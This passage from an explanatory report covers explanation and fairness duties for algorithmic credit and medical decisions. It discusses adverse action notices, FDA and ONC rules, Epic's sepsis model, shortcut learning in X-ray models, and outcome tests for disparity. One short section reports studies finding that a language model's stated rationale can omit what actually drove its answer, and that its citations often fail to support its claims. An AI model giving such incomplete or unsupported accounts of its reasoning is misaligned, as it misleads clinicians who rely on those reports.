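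The fall in risk is the more informative of the two results. When the developer gives the refused applicant a good applicant's payment record and compares her with other good applicants, the delinquency reason will tend to vanish even if the attribution method is poor, because an input with the same value as the reference group has little or no share.

FinRegLab suggests a further test that could expose a bad choice of reference group. The developer also replaces the inputs behind the reasons left off the list, to check whether any of them would have improved the score more. If the lender compares our applicant with a barely approved person who also has a delinquency, the notice will list only her card use. The test would show that her delinquency mattered more, because giving her a clean payment record lowers her risk by 0.72, while reducing her card use from 90% to 20% lowers it by only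 0.42.

Lenders can keep checking the notices after they start using the model, for instance by comparing the reasons given to similar applicants. A sudden change in the most common reasons may mean that different people are applying or that the model is behaving differently.

### Bank guidance on model risk

At a bank, people who didn't build the model also review it. Their work has long followed the Federal Reserve's 2011 supervisory letter SR 11-7 and related guidance from other bank regulators, which called for independent validators to challenge the developers' choices and for the bank to keep monitoring a model in use. FinRegLab describes validators rebuilding a model from its data to confirm that they get the same results. Some banks also make developers train a traditional model for comparison, so that validators can judge whether the gain in accuracy justifies the loss of simplicity.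 A few banks review the choice of explanation tool in the same way.

On 17 April 2026, SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance is not enforceable, so supervisors can't treat a departure from it as a violation in itself. It also excludes generative AI. It presumably still covers a transformer that outputs only a default score, even though such a model shares its basic design with language models. But a bank that had a language model draft its notices would have to look elsewhere for advice on checking the drafts.

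FinRegLab's description of bank practice refers to the older guidance, and banks may change how much they test now that it is no longer in force. Their duty to applicants doesn't depend on either guidance letter. A notice that gives the wrong principal reasons violates ECOA even if the bank has documented its model well.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people subject to certain automated decisions ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22).

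An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. She asked for an explanation, and the data protection authority ordered the agency to provide one. A federal court later agreed that the agency hadn't told her enough, but the authority in Vienna responsible for enforcing that decision refused to act, saying the agency had already complied. She challenged the refusal in a Vienna court, which asked the Court of Justice what the agency owed her.

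The Court ruled that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this standard, because an ordinary person couldn't understand them well enough to challenge the decision. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

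That is close to a counterfactual explanation. Our applicant could learn that the lender would have approved her if she had used less than a third of her card limit. A US notice doesn't have to include this. For a model with hundreds of inputs, the suggestion is harder to follow. In the tests by Blattner and colleagues, the changes that companies proposed for complex models usually failed to get applicants approved, and some lists of changes were far too long to follow. A company could more easily show how the score changes with a few important inputs, but it would still have to choose which ones.

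Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't rule out access in advance for all trade secrets. In practice, the authority might see the formula while the customer gets only an explanation of it.

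US lenders face less of a conflict over trade secrets, because they only need to name the main factors. US applicants are also better off in one respect, because ECOA covers refusals by loan officers as well as by computers, while the European right in this case applies only to automated decisions. A person who has the European right can often also ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

### Whether the reasons help applicants

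Supporters of US adverse action notices expect them to discourage discrimination, expose errors in people's records and teach borrowers how to qualify. The case for the notices is strongest when a record is wrong. Suppose our applicant's delinquency belongs to someone with a similar name. A notice that lists "recent delinquency" alerts her to the error, and the FCRA part names the credit bureau to contact. If the bureau corrects the record, the lender will approve her.

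But if the lender's choice of reference group means that her notice lists only card use, she won't know from it to look for the mistake. She could still order her free credit report and read it from start to finish. Any list of four or five reasons will leave out errors that contributed less to the refusal than the reasons listed, even if correcting several of those errors together would have changed the decision.

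More detailed reasons make errors easier to spot but can lead applicants to make worse financial choices. FinRegLab gives the example of "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans". An applicant who has never missed a mortgage payment will see immediately that this is wrong, but one who has may put the mortgage ahead of her other debts, even though serious delinquencies on those would probably have hurt her score just as much. Some lenders therefore write "recent delinquencies on credit accounts", which is better advice but makes errors harder to spot.

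Notices seem less useful for gaining approval later. The applicant can't quickly change some reasons, such as a short credit history or a bankruptcy that stays on her report for years. Even when she can act, the notice doesn't have to state how much change is enough. "You are using too much of your available credit" is clearer than "high credit utilisation", but our applicant couldn't learn from either that she needs to use less than a third. In the tests on US credit files, most applicants refused under the complex models still fell short after all four named inputs improved. The lender may also have retrained its model or changed its cut-off by the time she applies again, and another lender's model may weigh her file differently.

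Lenders often don't know how well their notices work. FinRegLab reports that lenders appear to test the wording on customers relatively rarely, and that they see clear reasons as a way to reduce complaints. A fall in complaints is weak evidence that people understand the notice, since an applicant who accepts a false reason doesn't complain either. A lender could learn more by randomly sending some refused applicants more specific reasons than others, then comparing how many in each group got an error corrected and how many qualified for credit a year later.

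## What a clinician is told about a recommendation

A US lender must give a refused applicant its reasons, but no federal law requires a similar notice when software recommends a biopsy or a drug. What the clinician learns depends largely on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies the software. The software isn't a medical device if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves and it meets three other conditions, and the developer can then sell it without FDA review. Otherwise it is a device, and the FDA can authorise it based on test results, even if nobody can explain a particular output.

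### When software escapes device regulation

Congress set the four conditions in 2016, and the FDA explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that isn't legally binding. To escape regulation, software must:

- not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace;
- work with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines;
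- support or give recommendations to a health professional without replacing her judgement;
- enable her to review the basis of those recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for and which inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested it, with enough detail for a clinician to judge whether the data they used represent her patients. The output should show relevant facts about the individual patient and list any missing inputs.

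One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatment options for kidney failure. It meets the condition because it names the guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match their criteria and indicates whether any expected information was missing. Another program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, based on the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but it is still a device because the clinician can't tell which information it takes from the record, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

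The FDA lists machine learning among the methods a developer might describe, so the condition doesn't automatically exclude neural networks. A developer could try to identify the key variables with Shapley values, but the FDA's guidance doesn't establish whether that would be enough. The law firm Covington criticises the FDA for not explaining how AI products can meet the conditions.

### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

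Under the guidance, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth condition, however much information it provides, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review it. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. A program that calculates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can therefore avoid regulation, but one that uses the same inputs to predict a heart attack in the next 24 hours counts as a device, as does a sepsis alert.

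The FDA's 2022 guidance reached the same result under the third condition. Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the law firm Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA's only support for its concern is a 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute. The citation is weak, but a nurse who has minutes to act on a sepsis alert doesn't have time to read a validation study.

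The 2026 guidance is more lenient about software that gives only one recommendation. In 2022, the FDA expected a list of options, which made little sense for a patient with only one suitable antibiotic. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Cooley describes such software as potentially exempt from the definition of a device. Covington's view that the FDA has changed only what it plans to enforce, not its interpretation of the law, fits the text better.

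The FDA doesn't explain how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate. Deciding this is a clinical judgement, and the physician may find it harder to question if the software never shows her the alternatives.

### Authorisation on measured performance

The program that scores our patient's chest scan is a device because it analyses an image, and even a perfect explanation of every score wouldn't change that. Its developer usually has to show the FDA that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, or apply through a separate route for new types of low- or moderate-risk device. Either way, the developer can rely on measured performance without explaining each output.

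IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, took the second route in 2018. *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 patients at 10 clinics. Among the 819 patients whose results could be analysed, the program had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%, compared with targets of 85% and 82.5% set in advance.

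Many AI medical devices have little public evidence behind them. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 903 AI devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. Only 56% of the summaries reported a clinical performance study. Of those studies, 8% followed patients forward in time and 2% were randomised. The FDA may have seen evidence that the summaries leave out, but a radiologist deciding how much to trust a score can't see it.

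### The rule on predictive tools in health records

Clinicians also get risk scores from electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the federal certification program for this software. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system, according to *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), a law firm's analysis published by Legal 500.

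From January 2025, ONC's HTI-1 rule required certified software with a predictive tool to give users 31 facts about the tool, known as source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises them: who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. These facts describe the tool in general, so a physician could learn from them whether anyone had tested it at other hospitals, but not why it gave her patient a risk of 50%. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to ask their managers and software developers to show them the source attributes.

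ONC has since reversed this policy. It proposed removing the requirement in December 2025 and published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, with effect from 28 December 2026. The rule removes the source attributes for all decision support tools, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive ones. ONC scaled back many of its other proposals, removing 14 certification criteria instead of 34, but it went ahead with this cut.

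ONC mainly argues that clinicians rarely opened this information while treating patients. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) attributes this claim to software developers, who also bore the cost of the requirement. ONC also argues that compliance discouraged investment and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and a separate federal rule against discrimination.

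Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the information was mainly for the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, so its low use at the bedside didn't make it useless. The American Hospital Association also opposed the change, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, but a small hospital may have little bargaining power with a large vendor. Device developers will still have duties to the FDA, but no federal rule will require developers of the many predictive tools outside FDA review to tell hospitals how well those tools perform. ONC has suggested that it may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, as a law firm notes in Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information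 Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

### The argument that reliability is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine shouldn't sacrifice accuracy to get explanations. Physicians often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone discovered its mechanism, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that patients do better with these treatments justifies their use.

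He also thinks physicians trust explanations too much, given that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong. For example, people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so it seemed reasonable that drugs that suppressed the irregular beats would save lives. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports a US trial in which two such drugs increased deaths instead. Of the 755 patients who took one of the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

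London wants developers to validate each system for a particular use, so his argument doesn't justify using a model just because it has a high AUC. He also warns against treating the associations a system finds as causes.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend a similar view in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, arguing that a physician can be justified in trusting an output if the process that produced it is usually reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from formal testing, checks that small changes in the setup don't upset the results, the system's past record and expert knowledge. They add that explanation tools don't remove the need for trust, because the physician then needs a reason to trust the explanation. This objection has some force because these tools often disagree about the same output.

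The comparison with drugs has limits, though. A drug trial usually assigns patients at random and measures what happens to them. Most tests of medical AI instead compare a model's outputs with stored records, which doesn't establish that patients benefit. A tablet is also the same in every hospital, while a model's inputs vary with the scanner, the staff's habits and how the hospital records data. Good results at one hospital may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will perform at another.

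### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this problem in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, using about 158,000 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. A neural network they trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

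The difference probably arose because the network could use signs of where an X-ray came from. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH images. A program that ignored the lungs and gave every Mount Sinai image a higher score would have had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. The researchers trained another network to identify the source, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two places. Possible clues included the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray.

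During the pandemic, many researchers built models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, often with positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) tested this approach in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*. Their networks had AUCs of about 0.99 on new images from the training sources but below 0.8 on images from other hospitals. Using saliency maps and artificially altered images, they found that the networks relied partly on text markers and the position of patients' shoulders.

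In both studies, testing at other hospitals exposed the failure, which supports London's emphasis on validation. But the COVID-19 researchers also needed explanation methods to find out what had gone wrong. Although saliency maps locate disease poorly, a developer who sees the same bright text marker on image after image has good reason to investigate.

Newer models have a related weakness. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models that accept both text and images. On questions based on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 answered about 81% correctly with the images and 68% without them. Some questions may be answerable from their text alone, but on 175 questions that clinicians judged impossible without the image, GPT-5 still got about 38% right without it, while guessing would give 20%. A high score on such a test therefore doesn't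 establish that a model can read scans. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, but a later model's higher score on the same questions would be ambiguous for the same reason.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, a large US supplier of health record software, offered hospitals a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although little independent evidence was available. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents.

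In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The researchers used an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended and counted only predictions made before sepsis began.

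| Measure | Result in Michigan |
|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 |
| Sensitivity | 33% |
| Specificity | 83% |
| Stays that would trigger an alert | 18% |
| Share of those stays in which the patient developed sepsis | 12% |

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, even though it would have produced alerts for nearly a fifth of all hospital stays. It identified only 183 cases in which clinicians had failed to give antibiotics promptly, where an alert would have been most useful. The study covered a single medical centre, so the model may have done better elsewhere.

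*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later Michigan study of 77,582 hospital stays, suggests one reason such a model can look better than it is. The Epic model's AUC was 0.62 for all predictions up to the time a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when the researchers excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, such as by ordering a blood culture. The model seemed to be relying on signs of the clinicians' own suspicions in the record. The pneumonia model's mistake about asthma had a similar cause.

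In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients (Ross, *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, STAT, 2022). Local training can help with differences between hospitals, but it doesn't ensure that alerts come before staff suspect sepsis, so each hospital still needs to test whether they do.

The FDA authorised another sepsis tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, in 2024. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues (2024) report in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* that it had an AUC of 0.81 on 698 patients at hospitals that hadn't supplied its training data. That is better evidence than results from the sites where a vendor developed its tool, but a hospital also needs to know whether the tool changes treatment and helps patients.

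Researchers found that Epic's model performed poorly in Michigan without having to explain any of its outputs. They needed access to the scores, the patients' outcomes and the time of each event. Reliability can therefore justify using an opaque model, provided the hospital has good evidence of it from similar patients, measured at the point when staff would use the output. The source attributes gave hospitals a simple way to ask for some of that evidence.

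### Checking a language model's citations and rationale

A language model can accompany its recommendation with a paragraph of reasons and links to the medical literature, which gives the physician more to check than a score does. If the model recommends a lower dose of a drug because of poor kidney function and cites a guideline, she can look up the patient's latest blood test and check whether the guideline exists, recommends the lower dose, and applies to someone with this patient's condition.

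These checks matter because a real citation may not support the sentence it follows. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, had several language models answer 800 medical questions. They used another model to compare each statement with its cited source, and this method agreed with doctors' judgements 88% of the time. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of the statements were not supported by their sources, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer systems may cite more accurately, but the physician still has to open the links to tell which sources support the statements.

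Many medical systems search the literature and add the relevant passages to the model's prompt before it answers. This makes invented references less likely, but the model may still misread a passage or leave out a guideline that recommends something else. A physician who checks only the links provided won't discover the omitted guideline.

A model's stated rationale can also leave out what determined its answer, as in the hint experiments by Afolabi and colleagues. If a referral letter names the wrong diagnosis and the model adopts it, the explanation might cite only symptoms that are in the record and not mention the letter.

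However, the FDA's condition is that a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation, and she can do this without knowing what happened inside the network. If the guideline and the blood test together justify the lower dose, she has a good reason to prescribe it, whatever led the model to suggest it. Under similar FDA reasoning, software that ranks cancer drugs can meet the condition if it identifies the studies that best match the patient, supplies the full reports and summarises the strength of each study. Citations could help a language model meet the condition in the same way, but only if the physician has the time and knowledge to use them.

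This approach works best when the evidence is public and the case resembles those in the guidelines. It works less well when the recommendation depends on many details of an unusual case, because the sources may support each step without supporting the conclusion.

### What patients are told

Patients usually learn even less about the software than their physicians do, though some states require disclosure. Since January 2025, California health facilities that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's health have had to say so and explain how to reach a person. The rule doesn't apply if a licensed professional reads and reviews the message first. Since September 2025, Texas has required health professionals who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients.

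Under these laws, patients learn that a clinician or clinic used AI, but no one is entitled to the reasons for an output. Our patient with a cough might learn that a program scored his scan without learning the score or how often the program is wrong. He can usually read the radiologist's report in his online record, but it may not mention the program.

Software that makes recommendations directly to patients can't use the exemption described above, because the third condition requires the user to be a health professional. The FDA may choose not to enforce the device rules for some patient software. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance contains no new policy for health chatbots or symptom checkers, so it remains unclear how the FDA will treat many of them.

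A physician can give a patient useful information even if she can't explain the model's calculation. Suppose the program gives a spot on our patient's lung a 50% risk of cancer, and the hospital has confirmed that the program is calibrated for patients like him. She can tell him that about half the people with this score turn out to have cancer, show him the spot, and compare the dangers of a biopsy with those of waiting. Durán and Jongsma stress that a reliable output doesn't settle what the physician should do. Two patients with the same risk may reasonably choose differently, for instance if one is too frail for surgery and wouldn't want treatment whatever the biopsy found.

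## Checking fairness without reading the model

To learn whether a program's risk scores are accurate for its Black patients, a hospital has to compare the scores with the outcomes in each group, because scores that are right on average may still be wrong for one group. Like the Michigan tests of Epic's sepsis model, this comparison doesn't require explaining any single output. A lender can compare its approvals and defaults by group in the same way.

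### Why deleting race doesn't remove it

US lenders are not allowed to judge applicants by race or sex, so developers leave both out of their credit models. But other inputs, alone or in combination, often carry the same information. These are called proxies.

A combination of inputs can reveal much more about whether an applicant belongs to a minority than a single input can. Suppose a fifth of a lender's applicants belong to a minority, and the lender records each applicant's neighbourhood, college and type of bank account. For each input, one value is three times as common among minority applicants as among others. If the lender knows only that an applicant has one of these values, the chance that she belongs to the minority is 43%. If it knows that she has all three, and the inputs are otherwise unrelated, the chance is 87%.

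A credit model can learn to distinguish minority applicants from others without any developer intending it. If minority applicants defaulted more often in the lender's records, for whatever reason, training will tend to use any combination of inputs that separates them from other applicants, because doing so reduces the model's error. FinRegLab points out that explanation tools can measure how much a single input matters, but can't directly identify the combinations a complex model builds from its inputs.

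In medical images, the proxy may be something no person can see. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. On X-rays, the networks had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, although radiologists can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. The researchers tested whether obvious factors such as body mass index and disease could explain this, but body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and disease with an AUC of 0.61. The networks could still predict race from badly degraded images.

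These networks were trained to predict race, so the results don't prove that a network trained to find pneumonia uses race. But the developer of a pneumonia model can't remove race from the images, since nobody knows which part of the image reveals it. The developer can still check whether the model misses pneumonia more often in one group than in another.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

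That check works only if the developer measures the right outcome. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a program that US health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra care. The program didn't use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the health systems treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need.

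The researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score at one large hospital and found that the Black patients were sicker. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. The reason was that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Correcting for this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

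The program predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so a hospital that checked its scores against actual costs would have found nothing wrong. The researchers found the problem by checking the scores against illness. They needed to know what the developer had trained the program to predict, but they didn't need to trace any output through the model. In a version they worked on with the developer, which predicted a mixture of cost and health, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score was 84% lower.

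Credit models could have a similar problem. A borrower who pays a higher interest rate has more to repay, and may default for that reason. If past lenders charged one group higher rates, the default records would make that group look riskier than it would have at equal rates.

### Outcome testing on two groups

Suppose the lender predicts the right outcome and its score is calibrated. It scores 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. In both groups, half the people in the high-risk band would default, compared with 10% of those in the low-risk band. The lender refuses everyone in the high-risk band.

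| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High band, refused | 200 | 500 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 100 | 250 |
| Low band, approved | 800 | 500 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 720 | 450 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 50% |
| Creditworthy applicants refused | 100 of 820 (12%) | 250 of 700 (36%) |
| Default rate among the approved | 10% | 10% |

The adverse impact ratio, a standard measure in US lending, divides one group's approval rate by the other's. Here it is 50/80, or 0.625. Under a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Lenders also use the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores among all applicants. The average risk is 18% in group A and 30% in group B, and the standardised difference is about 0.63. This measure doesn't depend on where the lender sets its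 cut-off.

The lender can defend its decisions by pointing out that a score means the same thing in both groups and that it applies the same rule to everyone. A creditworthy member of group B can object that she is three times as likely to be refused as a creditworthy member of group A. Both are right, and a better choice of cut-off can't satisfy both of them. The refusal rates are connected by simple arithmetic:

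share of repayers refused = odds of default × (repayers ÷ defaulters among the refused) × share of defaulters refused

In group A, 180 people would default and 820 would repay, so the odds of default are 0.22. Half of those refused would have repaid, which makes the middle factor 1, and the lender refuses 56% of the defaulters. The share of repayers refused is therefore 0.22 × 1 × 0.56 = 0.12. In group B, it is 0.43 × 1 × 0.83 = 0.36. Even if the lender could make the last two factors equal in both groups, this share would still be about twice as high in group B, because the odds of default are. The difference disappears only if both groups default equally often or if the lender never refuses anyone who would have repaid. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) and *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017)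 prove general versions of this conflict.

The lender could try to correct the imbalance by approving some people in group B's high band, chosen at random:

| | Group A | B, same rule | B, 300 more approved | B, 330 more approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 80% | 50% | 80% | 83% |
| Creditworthy applicants refused | 12% | 36% | 14% | 12% |
| Default rate among the approved | 10% | 10% | 25% | 26% |

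Each version of group B matches group A on one measure and differs on the other two. Either correction would also give many people loans they can't repay, and it would require the lender to treat applicants differently because of their group, which US law generally forbids.

Some models are still fairer than others despite this conflict. Blattner and colleagues found that different measures of disparity ranked real credit models in different orders, but some models, typically complex ones, did better than simpler models on every measure.

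Outcome tests are also harder in practice than in the table. The lender never learns which refused applicants would have repaid, so it has to estimate the 12% and 36% from the score itself. It often doesn't know applicants' race either and may have to estimate it, for example from surnames and addresses. Errors in estimating race can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is.

### Unequal accuracy in credit

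The example assumes that the score separates good risks from bad ones in both groups, which calibration doesn't guarantee. A score that gave every member of group B a 30% risk would be perfectly calibrated, because 300 of the 1,000 would default. But a lender that refused everyone above 25% would refuse all 700 people who would have repaid.

In *How Costly Is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found a milder form of this problem in US credit scores, which predicted default less precisely for historically underserved groups, such as minority and low-income borrowers. Most of the difference came from the data, especially thin credit files with few accounts, rather than from a formula that fitted these groups badly. In the paper's model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone would roughly halve the gap in approval rates. A lender can therefore fix only part of the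 problem by adjusting its model, and may also need other records, such as rent payments or bank transactions, for people who have borrowed little.

More flexible models can widen gaps between groups too. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared logistic regression with machine learning for predicting defaults on US mortgages. Switching to machine learning lowered the predicted risk for a smaller share of Black and Hispanic borrowers than of other borrowers. When the researchers simulated how lenders would set interest rates, rates differed more between groups under the machine learning model.

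The researchers concluded that most of the change came from the model's ability to fit more complicated relationships between the permitted inputs and default, and that only a small part came from the model inferring borrowers' race from those inputs. A more accurate model could therefore increase the gap even if the lender removed every proxy for race.

Blattner and colleagues found results more favourable to machine learning, with complex models that generally had smaller disparities and higher accuracy than their simple ones. They studied credit cards, not mortgages, and measured disparities mainly in scores and approvals, while Fuster and colleagues also simulated interest rates. The two studies don't settle whether machine learning helps or harms minority borrowers overall, so a lender needs to test its own model on its own applicants.

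### Searching for a fairer model

When a test reveals a disparity, the lender can look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that meets its business needs about as well but has a smaller gap between groups. Lenders have traditionally identified the inputs that contribute most to the gap and removed or adjusted them. Blattner and colleagues compared this approach with automated searches. Four of the seven companies in their study proposed fairer models, and the researchers added their own tool.

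Two of the proposals removed the inputs most closely linked to the disparity. The researchers' tool instead built fairness into training. It searched for the model that minimised

prediction error + *λ* × disparity

where the disparity was a version of the standardised mean difference. With *λ* at zero, this is ordinary training. As the developer raises *λ*, the program accepts more error in return for a smaller gap, and each value produces another model for the lender to consider. Another tool combined this method with adversarial debiasing, in which a second model analyses the disparities in each draft of the credit model and feeds the result back into training. A third automated method used no information about applicants' groups. It tried many combinations of inputs and settings, and a compliance team could then compare the resulting models for accuracy and fairness.

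Removing inputs made the models significantly less accurate and hardly reduced the disparity. The automated searches produced models with much smaller disparities and a smaller loss of accuracy. They also worked on new data with a different mix of applicants. Which automated tool was best depended on the type of credit model and the measure of disparity.

FinRegLab thinks the searches did better because they took more inputs into account. If the invented lender stops using neighbourhood, an applicant's college and type of bank account still put the chance that she belongs to the minority at 69%, so the model loses some accuracy but can still use those two inputs as a proxy. A search can instead adjust the weights of all three inputs and hundreds of others together.

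The researchers didn't test every traditional approach, and a person who removes inputs more thoughtfully than the two companies did might get better results. FinRegLab wants further research on whether the loss of accuracy falls mainly on particular subgroups. Somebody still has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and whether to accept a model that helps one minority but harms another.

### What group results can hide

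A lender can therefore find and reduce a disparity even if it cannot explain its model. The comparison in the table uses only arithmetic, and an outside regulator can repeat it without seeing the company's code.

But a ratio of 0.625 doesn't show what caused it. Group B may have lower incomes, its files may contain more errors, or the model may give too much weight to an input that is common in that group. Each cause needs a different remedy, but an automated search could narrow the gap in all three cases without correcting any errors in the files.

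Group results are also of little use to individuals. In the example, half of the 500 people refused in group B would have repaid, but the table doesn't show which half. A fairer model will approve some of them but may refuse people the old model would have accepted. An applicant whose file contains somebody else's missed payment needs to know why she was refused, because one wrong record doesn't noticeably change an approval rate. Group results can also hide bad treatment of small subgroups. A model might treat older Black women badly while its overall results for women, Black applicants and older applicants all look acceptable.

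Paired tests come closer to examining an individual decision. Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, changed only a sentence about religion in loan applications. Such tests can reveal that a model responds directly to a protected characteristic, but not whether it responds to proxies for that characteristic, because the rest of the application stays the same.

### The end of the effects test in Regulation B

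Until 2026, federal rules gave every US lender a reason to run these comparisons. Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which a lender treats people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, in which a neutral policy harms one group more than another. Under the usual disparate impact test, such a policy is lawful only if it serves a legitimate business need that the lender can't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. From 1977, Regulation B indicated that this "effects test" applied to credit under ECOA.

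The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the test, effective 21 July 2026, and added a statement that ECOA doesn't provide for it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) quotes the new official commentary, which still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies if the lender designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group. Suppose a credit card company's model produces the results in the two-group example. On the CFPB's reading, the company doesn't violate ECOA unless it intended to discriminate, even if it could have used an equally accurate model with a smaller gap.

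The CFPB's main argument rests on the statute's wording. ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The Supreme Court has found that other laws cover disparate impact when they refer to the consequences of an action. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and in 2015 the Court called such language centrally important. ECOA has no similar phrase. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original rule, relied on congressional reports instead of the text.

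Opponents reply that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" when it first recognised disparate impact in employment law in 1971, three years before Congress passed ECOA. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments also stated that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The opponents' best comparison is probably with a different section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. Its wording is close to ECOA's and doesn't mention effects, yet the Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that the Court explained this holding only briefly, and that the same section has an exemption for appraisers that makes sense only if the section covers disparate impact. ECOA has no such exemption.

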